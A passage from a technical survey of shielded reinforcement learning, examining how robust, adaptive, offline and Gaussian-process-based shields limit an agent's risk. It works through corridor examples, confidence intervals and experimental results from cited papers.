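The term b accounts for the use of an approximate β, and d is the largest error in any learned distribution. Δ is the largest difference between the lowest achievable risk in the learned model and in the true one. κ is a safety margin, meaning that some policy must keep its risk at least κ below the permitted level, even in the worst case. T comes from the proof, which compares the shielded agent with one that follows the best safe policy for T steps and then switches to the policy with margin κ.

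The bound shrinks to zero as the data grows, but it is loose for realistic amounts. With γ = 0.95, κ = 5%, d = 0.1% and the other error terms set to zero, ε is about 0.57, so the theorem allows a loss of 57% of the difference between the worst and best conceivable return. To reduce the loss to 2.5%, d has to fall to about 0.001%, which takes about 370,000 trials even for a single transition that never occurs.

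### Tests of the robust shield

The paper tests the method in three simulated environments, each in two variants:

| Environment | What must not happen | Required probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | More than 50 uses of the fast setting | 50% |
| Media streaming, variant | A randomly changing danger level rises above 20 | 50% |
| Grid with bombs | The agent steps on a bomb | 50% |
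| Grid with bombs, variant | After a bomb, the agent fails to reach a medic within 10 steps and stay there for another step | 99% |
| Pacman | The ghost catches the agent | 95% |
| Pacman, slippery | The ghost catches the agent | 50% |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields. One used the true probabilities and one used maximum-likelihood estimates. The other two used confidence intervals, one with a known graph and the other with a known minimum probability. For each of the learned shields, a program took between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, and the intervals had an overall confidence of 95%. The agents then trained under the finished shield.

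Both kinds of interval shield met the required safety probability wherever the program could build them. With little data, it sometimes couldn't. In slippery Pacman, for example, the intervals were at first so wide that no policy was safe in the worst case. As the samples increased, the reward under these shields rose towards that under the shield built with the true probabilities. Shields built from maximum-likelihood estimates often earned high rewards from the start, but at small and moderate sample sizes they frequently fell short of the required safety probability, including in Pacman.

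The tests are only a rough check of the safety level. Each result comes from 45 evaluation episodes, 15 from each of three training runs. A policy that violated safety in 3% of episodes, three times the rate the 99% rule permits, would still have a 25% chance of completing all 45 without a violation. Such a test can detect the failures of the maximum-likelihood shields more easily than small shortfalls of the interval shields, so the case for the interval shields' safety depends mainly on the theorem.

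All the data came from simulator runs before the shielded learning began. The program could try every action in every state, including fatal actions, any number of times. At 20,000 samples for each action in each state, the grid with bombs would need 22.5 million simulated steps. A shielded robot could not gather such data itself.

The abstractions in these tests were also favourable. In Pacman, the shield keeps 4,624 abstract states and ignores the coins, which can be arranged in 2²⁸ ways for each configuration of agent and ghost. The coins don't affect how the agent or the ghost moves, so the true abstract probabilities exist. These probabilities also exist in the media-streaming variant, where the shield ignores how full the data buffer is. But conditional determinism fails there, because packets arrive and leave at random and the abstract record doesn't contain them, so the theorem about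 reward doesn't cover this test, although the safety theorem does.

### Shields from a fixed dataset

If no simulator is available and experiments are dangerous, the only data may be a log of past behaviour. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only from such a log. Galesloot and colleagues add a shield to safe policy improvement, a family of offline methods that look for a policy at least about as good as the baseline, the policy that produced the log. The best-known of these methods changes the baseline only where the log contains enough examples and copies it everywhere else, including any unsafe actions the baseline takes in rarely visited states.

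The designer supplies the graph, a set of unsafe states and a set of target states. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute Hoeffding intervals from the log, with the chance of error shared over all transitions.
2. For each action in each state, compute the probability of reaching a target before any unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities in the intervals and the safest possible behaviour afterwards.
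3. Permit the action if this probability exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the permitted risk.
4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline, spread their probability evenly over the permitted ones, and run the policy improvement with permitted actions only.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, every permitted action also meets the threshold in the real environment. The proof assumes that each state has at least one such action. If a state has none, their program permits the action that comes closest to the threshold and any others nearly as good, and the guarantee does not hold there.

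The experiments compared two improvement methods with and without the shield on four benchmarks, with 1,000 repetitions each. The confidence was 90%, and θ was 20% in the three small benchmarks and 1% in a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. With small datasets, the shielded methods had higher average returns than the unshielded ones, and the difference was larger in the worst 1% of runs. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative return.

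These measurements are of reward, so they test safety only indirectly. A negative return means the policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state, because only unsafe states carry a negative reward. But the risk can still be above θ when the return is positive.

The intervals can't explain all of the improvement on the smallest datasets. By the formula in step 1, an action in Frozen Lake with four samples or fewer has a margin of more than 100%, so its intervals stretch from almost 0 to 1. In states with so few samples, the shield has no information beyond the graph. Knowing which moves can lead to a hole is evidently valuable, but that knowledge comes from the designer, not the log.

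The program also differs slightly from the proof. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed rate alone, but the program places each interval around an estimate that mixes the observed rate with a prior, which pulls the estimates towards equal probability. With two possible outcomes and the prior setting for Frozen Lake, an outcome that never occurred in 100 trials gets an estimate of 3.7% instead of 0. The stated confidence would need an extra allowance for this shift.

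In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline performed worse as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues explain that narrower intervals let more actions pass the fixed threshold, including some risky ones. They set the threshold to suit small datasets, where wide intervals make the shield block more actions.

### Why a threshold in every state is not enough

The threshold θ limits the risk of each permitted action, assuming the agent acts safely afterwards, but leaves out the risks the agent has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, by Linus Heck and colleagues, shows that such thresholds don't limit the overall risk even if the model is exact.

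Their example has three states in a row. The last has an unavoidable 10% risk of an accident, and in each of the first two the agent may accept an additional 10%. Suppose the total risk should stay below 20%. Taking the extra risk in the first state and playing safely afterwards gives a risk of 19%, so a shield with a 20% threshold permits it. In the second state, the shield calculates the risk afresh, gets 19% again, and permits the extra risk there too. An agent that takes both extra risks has a 27.1% chance of an accident.

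The excess can be much larger. In a power-management problem, an agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 47.9%. Heck and colleagues gave it a shield that blocks an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by too much. The probability remained 47.9% at safety thresholds of 1%, 5% and 20%.

A shield that tracks the whole history can keep the total risk below the threshold, but it has to block some safe policies. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to room A or room B, each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 50%. An agent that picks the fatal action in only one of the rooms is safe by this standard, but an agent that picks it in both always dies. When the agent tries the fatal action in A, the shield has no information about what it would have done in B. Blocking the action in either room interferes with a safe policy, and permitting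 it in both is unsafe. Heck and colleagues prove from an example of this kind that, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can guarantee safety in every environment without interfering with some safe policy.

Safe shields start by permitting only the safest actions. A program goes through recorded histories and permits each recorded choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the threshold. In the example, the shield permits whichever fatal action comes first in the record and never permits the other. In the power-management problem, the same agent under such a shield had risks of 1.0%, 5.0% and 9.7% at thresholds of 1%, 5% and 20%. The shield permitted between 79% and 91% of the agent's choices, compared with 77% for a shield that tolerates no risk. These shields require a fully known model.

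The violation budget in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the impossibility result by requiring more information from the agent. Before the coin toss, the agent must divide its 50% budget between the rooms. One safe policy assigns 100% to A and nothing to B, the other does the reverse, and the shield can permit both because the agent declares the division in advance. To simplify learning, the program used in the experiments restricted this choice by adding the same margin to β in every possible next state, which here gives each room 50%. The agent may then choose the fatal action half of the time in either room, but it can't follow either of the two original policies.

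## What happens when the shield is recomputed while the agent learns?

A shield recomputed during training limits which transitions the agent can observe, and those transitions affect the next shield. Accidents lead to corrections when a shield is too permissive, but a shield that is too strict can stay that way until training ends, because it blocks the actions that would reveal the error. Offline methods avoid this feedback by collecting all the data first, but a robot without a simulator or a log can't use them and has to learn from the actions its shield allows.

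### Why a false "unsafe" verdict lasts

Suppose the agent slips on 1% of its advances from 6, and the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 5%. The program lets the agent advance ten times, then estimates the risk by dividing the number of slips by ten. There is a 9.6% chance that the agent slips at least once. If it does, the estimated risk is at least 10%, so the shield blocks "advance" at 6. The agent can't try again, so the estimate never changes, and the shield permanently blocks an action that it should permit.

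If the true slip rate is instead 8%, ten trials often contain no slip, and the shield wrongly permits the action. This error corrects itself because the agent keeps advancing, and its falls raise the estimate until the shield blocks the action.

A robust shield can block a safe action even when the agent has had no bad luck. Before the first trial, the interval for the slip rate runs from almost 0 to almost 100%, so the shield blocks "advance" at 6 and the agent never collects the data that would narrow the interval. Brorholt and colleagues point out that such a shield treats an action known to be risky in the same way as one that the agent has hardly tried. The two can be told apart from the intervals, because an action is known to be too risky when even the lower end of its risk is above the threshold, but may still be safe when only the upper end is.

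### Getting evidence about blocked actions

An optimistic shield uses the most favorable probabilities in the intervals, so it permits an action until the data show that it is too risky. The agent therefore has to fall before the shield can block the action, and it may fall many times if updates are rare. If the agent advances from 6 once per episode, slips 20% of the time, and the shield updates every 1,000 episodes, the agent would fall about 200 times before the first update. The permissive starting shield of Tappler and colleagues has a similar drawback.

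Alternatively, the agent can keep a strict shield and occasionally ignore it. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent choose at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks, in 5% of steps. In the corridor, the agent then advances from 6 on 2.5% of its visits, so 100 trials take about 4,000 visits. It also advances from 7 at the same rate, although the graph already shows that this always ends in the hole. After 28 visits to 7, the agent has about an even chance of having fallen. Excluding actions with a lower end above the threshold would avoid these falls. For future work, Brorholt and colleagues suggest favouring states and actions that the agent has rarely tried.

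Prior data can remove the need for risky exploration during training. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that such data come from a simulator or from earlier runs. If they come from earlier runs in the real environment, someone already took the risk of collecting them. A cautious operator's log contains few of the actions that a strict shield blocks, so it may not help where evidence is most needed.

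A program could also change the shield's strictness during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) allowed the threshold to change during operation. Brorholt and colleagues propose starting with an optimistic shield and gradually demanding more safety, but they kept the threshold constant in their experiments. Such a schedule would move most accidents to the start of training, so it suits settings where early accidents do little harm.

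### The linearly updated interval

The less data an interval method needs, the less the agent has to explore outside the shield. The default estimator in the work of Brorholt and colleagues comes from Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, who adapted a statistical method published by Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin in 2009. It starts with a prior interval for each transition and a prior strength n, which is the number of trials that the prior interval counts for. After N new trials, k of which produced the transition, the new ends are

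lower′ = (n · lower + k) / (n + N)

upper′ = (n · upper + k) / (n + N)

The program stores two values of n, initially 5 and 10 in the experiments, and adds N to both after each update. It normally uses the larger value. If an outcome's observed rate falls outside its current interval, which Suilen and colleagues call a prior-data conflict, the program uses the smaller value, which gives the new data more weight. The new interval can extend beyond the old one, so the method can recover from an interval that missed the true value.

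Suppose the prior interval for the slip at 6 runs from 0.01% to 99.99%. If the agent slips once in 100 advances, the data agree with the prior and the new interval runs from 0.9% to 10.0%. If it never slips, the observed rate of 0 is below the prior interval, so the program uses the smaller strength and the new upper end is 5/105, or 4.8%.

The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the random error in the observed rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so after enough trials the interval is too narrow to account for that error. If an action has two equally likely outcomes and the program applies the formula once to 100 trials, the interval contains the true value of 50% about 63% of the time. With 10,000 trials, it does so only about 7% of the time. The interval still converges to the true value, because its centre does.

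*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) likewise notes that the linear update does not guarantee that the learned model includes the true one, though in practice it has given tighter results that were still sound. That paper's version sets the initial strength to 0, so both ends of the interval in the formula above equal k/N after the first update, giving a point estimate. A positive strength provides some protection against permitting a clearly risky action. With the settings of Suilen and colleagues, an action passes a 5% threshold after 100 trials only if it never led to a fall, and the same holds for the Clopper–Pearson interval.

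Suilen and colleagues designed the update for a loop that someone can stop at any time. The program explores with the policy that is best under the most favourable probabilities in the intervals, updates the intervals, and then computes a robust policy as its output. Optimistic exploration does no harm in their setting because they may sample the environment freely. They tested the loop on six benchmarks, with 100 repetitions each. On all six, the linear update was the first method to find an optimal policy, though intervals from Hoeffding's inequality did about equally well on some. Policies based on point estimates often performed worse in the true environment than the learned model predicted. Interval methods usually avoided this error.

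The update can also follow a changing environment if the program caps the prior strength. Suilen and colleagues swapped the probabilities of a benchmark's actions partway through learning, and only the linear update found the optimal policy both before and after the change. Lower caps made it adapt faster. But a cap also gives old evidence less weight, so the program can underestimate rare dangers. With both strengths capped at 100 and an update after every 100 trials, 1,000 advances without a slip would bring the upper end down to about 0.01%. The one-sided 95% upper bound from the same record is 0.3%, about thirty times higher.

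### A shield that adapts during training

Brorholt and colleagues address an agent that has no simulator and may cause real damage as it learns. They want a final policy that is safe enough and earns a high reward, with few violations during training. These aims conflict, because the agent may have to take a risk to discover a better or safer route. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an untrained policy and no recorded transitions.
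2. Before the first episode, and again after every u episodes, estimate the transition probabilities from all the data so far and compute a new shield.
3. At each step, take a random action with probability ε. Otherwise, take the action that the policy rates highest among those the shield permits.
4. Record the transition and update both the count and the policy, then return to step 2 or 3.

The policy is a table of Q-values. The default settings are ε = 5% and u = 1,000. The program knows the graph from the start but has no access to the true probabilities. The designers also subtract a penalty for violations from the reward.

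The shield permits an action if the estimated risk of a violation within the next h steps is at most θ, assuming the agent then acts as safely as possible. By default, h is 100 and θ is 5%. If no action passes, the shield falls back on the least risky actions. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but θ then no longer limits the risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* similarly falls back on the safest action.

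The program can estimate the probabilities with a maximum a-posteriori (MAP) estimate, a probably approximately correct (PAC) interval, or a linearly updated interval. The MAP estimate is a single number that combines the data with a prior. The PAC interval uses Hoeffding's inequality and a stated confidence, and is the only one of the three with a guarantee based on finitely many samples. All three converge to the true probabilities if the number of visits to every transition grows without limit, but a shield can prevent those visits.

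The estimator affects how many trials the agent needs at 6 before the shield lets it advance. The table covers the case where no slips occur. The MAP estimate has a prior weight of 10 for each outcome, and the PAC interval has 90% confidence for the whole corridor.

| What the shield uses for the slip rate | Trials needed with a 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| Lower end of either interval (optimistic) | 0 |
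| Upper end of the linearly updated interval (robust) | 95 |
| MAP estimate | 162 |
| Upper end of the PAC interval (robust) | 1,127 |

The MAP estimate is more cautious here than the linearly updated interval. With this prior, the program starts as if each of the two outcomes had already happened nine times, so its initial estimate of the slip rate is 50%.

### Five simulated environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations of the algorithm and ran each one 100 times. They compared the agent with the adaptive shield to an unshielded agent and an "oracle" agent, whose shield uses the true probabilities. After training, they measured the average reward over 1,000 episodes and used a verification program to calculate the final policy's exact probability of an unsafe episode.

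| Environment | States | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Coming too close to another plane that changes altitude at random |
| Antlion | 400 | Slipping towards a stationary predator, more often when near it |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Slipping into holes on the way to several goals |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choosing the riskier and more rewarding of two long roads |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Being dragged into a gravity well while visiting checkpoints |

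In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle. The unshielded agent was generally less safe despite the penalties. In the gravity environment, the unshielded agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, compared with 4.5% for the oracle and about 4% for the adaptive shield with default settings. The adaptive shield's reward was 8.27, less than half the oracle's 19.86, so the missing knowledge reduced performance much more than safety.

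The first shield usually relied on the fallback, because every action looked too risky. The first update, after 1,000 episodes, often completely changed which actions the shield permitted, and the reward temporarily fell in the antlion, sinkholes and gravity environments. The policy had learned its Q-values under the old shield and had to adapt to the new one. After one or two updates, most shields rarely needed the fallback except in the aircraft environment, where learning the other plane's random movements takes more data. Shields with robust PAC intervals sometimes still needed the fallback in other environments, because their intervals remained too wide.

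The average error of the learned models fell most at the first update and changed little afterwards. Brorholt and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because the agent would have to take unnecessary risks to estimate transitions that its policy rarely uses. They also mapped the agent's movements in the antlion environment over 10,000 episodes. The agent reached the goal along a few narrow paths with either kind of robust interval, but almost never left the area around the start with the MAP estimate. The unshielded agent and the oracle explored much more widely.

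Robust estimates did not always produce safer final policies. In the aircraft environment, the default shield's final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although θ was 5%. The shield mostly used the fallback, so it didn't enforce the threshold. Brorholt and colleagues also attribute the result to feedback between the shield and the data. The agent first finds an imperfect route and collects data along it, which narrows the intervals there. Other routes keep wide intervals, so a robust shield rates them as worse, even if one of them is safer. The shield keeps the agent on the route it already knows. An optimistic shield lets the agent try the alternatives unless earlier experience has shown them to be unsafe.

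An experiment tested the value of ignoring the shield by comparing random exploration over all actions with random exploration over permitted actions only. When restricted to permitted actions, the agent generally stopped trying new ones once the shield had found one acceptable route. This made no significant difference to the reward in some environments, where the first route was good enough. In the antlion and gravity environments, the restriction kept the agent from finding more promising routes.

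### How often to update

The delay between updates affected both reward and safety, but no single delay was best in every environment. Each cell in the table gives the final policy's reward and its probability of an unsafe episode. In the crossroads environment, every delay gave a reward of 5.12 and a 0.0% probability of an unsafe episode.

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
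|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.99; 10.5% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.81; 7.8% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | −10.46; 11.0% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.17; 3.7% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 84.78; 4.1% | 57.05; 3.6% | 54.40; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32; 0.0% | 2.95; 1.9% | 8.27; 3.9% | 11.02; 3.5% | 12.92; 8.2% |

The aircraft policy's risk fell steadily from 12.9% to 7.0% as the delay between updates increased. Perhaps an early update, based on few episodes, commits the agent to a poor route before it has tried others, as in the explanation above. In the gravity environment, longer delays brought more reward, but a delay of 2,000 episodes also brought twice the risk of the default. A designer can't choose the delay based only on how much computation it requires, and these results provide no general rule for choosing it.

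### How far ahead the shield looks

The horizon h determines which risks count when the shield evaluates an action. A short horizon is dangerous if an action commits the agent to a risk that appears much later. Brorholt and colleagues built the crossroads environment to show this. At the start, the agent chooses a road and must then follow it for 100 steps.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
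|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a shield horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the riskier road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe. Most of the danger probably comes late on the riskier road. If the risk were spread evenly over 100 steps, it would be about 0.5% per step, and a shield with a 12-step horizon would already calculate a risk of about 6% and block the road.

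In the gravity environment, a longer horizon reduced the risk gradually but also removed almost all of the reward, partly because the uncertainty in the intervals accumulates over the steps. If every step carries the same unknown risk, a shield that allows a 5% risk over 6 steps can accept an interval whose upper end is about 0.85% per step. Over 200 steps, the upper end can be only about 0.026%. With the linear update, the agent would need about 580 trials without an accident for the 6-step horizon and about 19,500 for the 200-step horizon. Extending the horizon beyond the length of an episode has no further effect. Aircraft episodes end after 20 steps, and the risk there stayed at 8.3% for every horizon from 25 to 200.

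### Keeping intervals valid at every update

A 95% interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true value if a program computes it once, after a number of trials fixed in advance. If the program computes ten such intervals during training, the chance that at least one misses can be as high as 50% (10 × 5%). It is usually lower, because successive intervals share most of their data. For ten intervals computed at evenly spaced points on normally distributed data, it is about 19%. If the program keeps recomputing the interval forever, the chance approaches 100%.

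A single miss can lead to repeated unsafe actions, because the resulting shield stays in place until the next update. A learner that finds a rewarding action the shield wrongly permits may take it in every episode until then.

One remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error among the updates. For a total of 5% over ten updates, each interval may have a 0.5% chance of missing the true value. With Hoeffding's inequality and 100 trials, this increases the margin from 13.6% to 17.3%. If the number of updates is not known in advance, the program can give update j a share of 5%/(j(j + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than 5%.

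Shielding creates a further problem, because earlier results can affect how many trials an action gets. After an unlucky start, the shield blocks the action, which ends its trials. A time-uniform bound accounts for this because it holds for all numbers of trials at once. An interval formula for a fixed number of trials does not, even with a separate allowance for each update. A simple time-uniform bound divides the permitted 5% error among all possible numbers of trials, giving 5%/(n(n + 1)) to each number n. The margin at 100 trials is then 25.4%. More refined bounds, called confidence sequences, can be narrower.

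With time-uniform bounds, a program can also keep only the overlap of all the intervals it has computed for a transition. If every interval contains the true probability, so does the overlap. Each update can then only shrink the set of possible models, so the worst-case risk of each action never rises. This makes later robust shields more permissive, at least as long as none of them needs the fallback.

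For their PAC intervals, Brorholt and colleagues permit a 10% error for each learned model and divide it among the transitions but not among the updates. A run of 10,000 episodes with the default delay includes nine updates after the initial shield, so the errors could add up to 90%. Suilen and colleagues also state their guarantee for one learned model at a time and make no allowance for repeated updates. The formula in their paper also divides the margin by the number of transitions, when it should divide the permitted error. This makes the intervals narrower instead of wider, so they do not support the stated confidence. The linear update has no confidence level, so it has no permitted error to divide.

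*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by computing the shield once, from data collected beforehand, so a single confidence level covers both training and later use. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), experts instead design adaptive shields with the help of a theorem prover. The paper reports probabilistic safety guarantees for the whole process.

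Better intervals alone would not give Brorholt and colleagues' algorithm a safety guarantee during training, because its random actions bypass the shield and its fallback can permit actions above the threshold. To guarantee a limit on total risk, a designer would have to either count both against a violation budget or remove them and accept that the agent may never learn which blocked actions are safe.

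## What lets experience refine a model of continuous dynamics?

In a continuous system, the agent almost never visits the same state twice, so a program can't learn what an action does by counting its outcomes in each state. It has to use samples from some states as evidence about others, which is valid only under an assumption about how those states are related.

Suppose the position in the corridor can be any number from 0 up to the hole at 8. "Advance" moves the agent from x to x + 1 + f(x), where f is unknown because the floor slopes. The agent advances once from position 4 and travels 1.2, so f(4) = 0.2. Without a further assumption, we can't infer anything about f(6) from this step. Suppose, then, that f changes by at most k per unit of distance (Lipschitz continuity). With k = 0.3, f(6) is at most 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8, so advancing from 6 takes the agent no further than 7.8, and the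 shield can permit the move. If k were 0.5 instead, f(6) could be as high as 1.2, so the agent could reach 8.2 and fall.

Some methods learn the dynamics with an error bound and use both to check safety, often by building a finite model. Others prove safety in advance for a whole family of equations and use data only to narrow the range of the unknown parameters.

### Testing sample points in every cell

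*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* computes the transitions between grid cells without assuming that the dynamics are smooth. It requires a simulator that can start in any state, so the evidence does not come from the agent's experience. For each cell and action, the method simulates one step from n evenly spaced points per dimension and lists every cell where a simulation ends. The list omits any cell that the system can reach only from points between those sampled. The paper therefore claims statistical safety rather than a hard guarantee.

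The main example is again the bouncing ball. With three points per dimension, more than 99% of random test steps ended in a listed cell. In another test, an agent acted at random under the shields for a million episodes. On a grid of 900,000 cells, the shield built from two points per dimension failed. The shield built from four points per dimension had no failures, so its failure rate is below about five in a million episodes at 99% confidence.

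Adding points can also reveal that a shield relied on missing transitions. For a voltage converter on a coarse grid, two points per dimension produced a shield, but with three or four points the program found no safe strategy from the starting state. The two-point shield passed its random tests, so its missing transitions were either rare or harmless in practice.

A program can instead calculate all successors of a cell as a set and round outwards, which gives an over-approximation. For the ball, this took 41 hours on a grid of 3.6 million cells, compared with 19 minutes for sampling with four points per dimension. A compromise is to use a Lipschitz constant L, which guarantees that two states that start a distance d apart end at most L·d apart. The program can then widen each simulated outcome by L times the distance between the sampled state and the furthest state it represents. The cells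 that the widened outcomes touch include every possible successor.

### Gaussian process regression

Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown function from samples and also calculates how uncertain the estimate is at each point. It starts from a prior, which treats the function as a random draw from a large family of functions. A formula called the kernel specifies how closely the function's values at two points are related. A common choice is

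k(x, x′) = s² · exp( −(x − x′)² / (2l²) )

where s is the typical size of the function's values and l, the length scale, is the distance over which the relation fades. The program then gives more weight to functions that fit the samples. Their weighted average at x is the prediction μ(x), and their spread is the standard deviation σ(x).

For a single exact sample y at distance d, let ρ = exp(−d²/(2l²)). Then

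μ = ρ · y and σ = s · √(1 − ρ²)

With s = 0.5, l = 2 and the sample f(4) = 0.2, this gives:

| Position | Predicted f | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Near the sample, the estimate is close to the measured value and fairly certain. Far away, it returns to the prior. With many noisy samples, the same calculation uses matrices:

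μ(x) = k(x, X) · (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ · Y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) · (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ · k(X, x)

Here X and Y are the sampled inputs and outputs, K contains the kernel values for all pairs of inputs, and σₙ² is the noise variance.

The standard deviation describes a random function, but the corridor's floor is fixed. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, therefore use a bound that holds for a fixed function whose norm is at most B. The norm depends on the kernel, and it is large for functions that are large or that bend sharply within a length scale. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at x is then at most

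ε(x) = σ(x) · √(B² − γ) + √( (λ(x)/2) · ln(2/δ) )

The first term allows for the values the function might take between the samples, and γ is the part of B² that the samples account for. The second term allows for noise in the samples, and λ(x) grows with the size of that noise.

In the corridor, the single sample is exact, so the second term is zero and γ is 0.2²/0.5² = 0.16. With B = 1, the error at 6 is at most 0.36. An agent that advances from there lands no further than 7.49, so the shield can permit the move. With B = 3, the error could be 1.18 and the agent could land at 8.30. A second exact sample at 5.5 would reduce the standard deviation at 6 to 0.12 or less, so the error would be at most 0.37 even with B = 3. More data makes the error bound less dependent on B, but only near the samples.

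### From an error bound to intervals between cells

To build an interval MDP whose states are the cells, Reed and Lahijanian first divide the possible random disturbances into parts with known probabilities. For each cell, action and part, the program then does the following:

1. Predict where the action takes the whole cell, and shift the result by all disturbances in the part.
2. Widen the result by the error bound. (The paper instead grows or shrinks the target cell, which has the same effect.)
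3. If the widened result lies entirely inside a target cell, add the part's probability, reduced by the chance that the error bound fails, to the lower bound for that target.
4. If it touches a target cell, add the part's full probability to the upper bound for that target. Otherwise, add only the part's probability times the chance that the error bound fails.

Suppose the program predicts that "advance" moves the agent by 1.2 everywhere in the cell from 6 to 6.4. Each step also varies at random by up to 0.4 in either direction, and the program divides this range into eight equal parts. If the prediction is right, the agent cannot fall from anywhere in the cell. The upper bound on its risk depends on the error bound and the cell size, as follows (leaving out δ):

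| Cell | Error bound 0.25 | Error bound 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 6.4 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 to 6.2 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 6.2 to 6.4 | 37.5% | 12.5% |

A shield with a 5% threshold permits the move only in the left half of the cell, and only after the program has both split it and collected more data. Dividing the noise into finer parts would also help.

Smaller cells require a lot of computation in high dimensions, and Brorholt and colleagues warn in their work on changing coordinates that refining a grid quickly becomes infeasible. *Uppaal Coshy* lets the designer choose a different cell width for each dimension, so the grid can be fine only in the dimensions where detail matters.

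### The deep-kernel shield

Reed and Lahijanian use a "deep kernel", which passes the state through a neural network before applying an ordinary kernel. The network learns features that make the dynamics easier to predict. Once the interval MDP is ready, their algorithm computes the highest risk of a violation across all permitted policies and all probabilities within the intervals. It removes every action whose risk reaches the threshold p and repeats the calculation with the rest. When a state has no acceptable action left, the algorithm keeps the least risky one and marks the state as unverified if the risk there is still too high.

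Reed and Lahijanian prove that the algorithm terminates and that, from any verified state, every policy the shield permits has a violation risk below p. A third theorem extends this guarantee to the continuous system. The algorithm evaluates each action under the riskiest behaviour permitted afterwards, so it avoids the accumulation of risk that Heck and colleagues found in shields with a separate threshold for each state. In their three-state example with a 20% limit, it blocks the optional risk in the first state and permits it in the second, for a total of 19%. This excludes the policy that takes the risk only in the first state, even though that policy's total is also 19%. The permitted set therefore doesn't contain every safe policy, although Reed and Lahijanian call it "maximal".

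The guarantee is also less clear for infinite runs than the theorems imply. The interval formulas give every step a small chance, due to δ, of ending anywhere, including in a violation. In a worst-case calculation over an infinite run, these chances make a violation certain unless the program stops calculating early. In reality, the errors are not independent from step to step, because an unrepresentative dataset causes the same error about a cell on every visit.

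The first experiments used a nonlinear system with two state variables, 1,000 samples per control mode and a 5% threshold. Building the interval MDP took about 16 minutes, and computing the shield took less than a second. No shielded run violated its specification in a million simulated runs of 1,000 steps for each task. One specification required a wet agent to stay away from a charging station until it had visited a drying area or three steps had passed. Under that shield, the agent could still visit both its reward zone and the charger repeatedly.

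The larger experiment used Basilisk, a flight-approved simulator, to simulate an Earth-observing satellite with 35 actions. The model had six inputs, including battery power and wheel speeds, and used 125,000 samples per mode. Building its 51,450 states took 17 hours, but computing the shield took under five minutes. A thousand simulated satellites then chose actions at random for ten orbits. All of them failed without the shield and none failed with it, which puts the shielded failure rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

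However, the satellite's shield guaranteed safety only for the next two steps, and even then it found no action it could verify as safe in 20.4% of the states. When Reed and Lahijanian required permanent safety, it found no safe actions. They suspect that the six inputs leave out relevant information, such as the direction of the wheels' momentum. They built the model only once, from independent samples. A learning agent could supply new samples, but each model takes 17 hours, so the agent could update the shield only rarely.

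### Predicting an escape instead of solving a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does not use a grid. It assumes that the designer supplies a backup policy and a region in which this policy keeps the system safe forever. Before each action, the shield predicts the result of taking that action and then following the backup policy for up to N steps. It permits the action only if the predicted states stay safe and end in the region. Otherwise, the backup policy acts immediately.

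In the corridor, the backup policy could be "retreat", and its safe region could be the positions from 0 to 4. If the agent chooses to advance from 5.8, the model predicts that it will reach about 7 and that each retreat will then move it back by about 1. Four retreats would bring it to about 3, so the shield permits the advance if the uncertainty is small enough. If N allows only three predicted steps, the prediction covers the advance and two retreats and ends at about 5, so the shield blocks a safe action. The shield also blocks actions after which some other policy could save the agent but the backup policy could not. Solving an abstract game would take all available policies into account.

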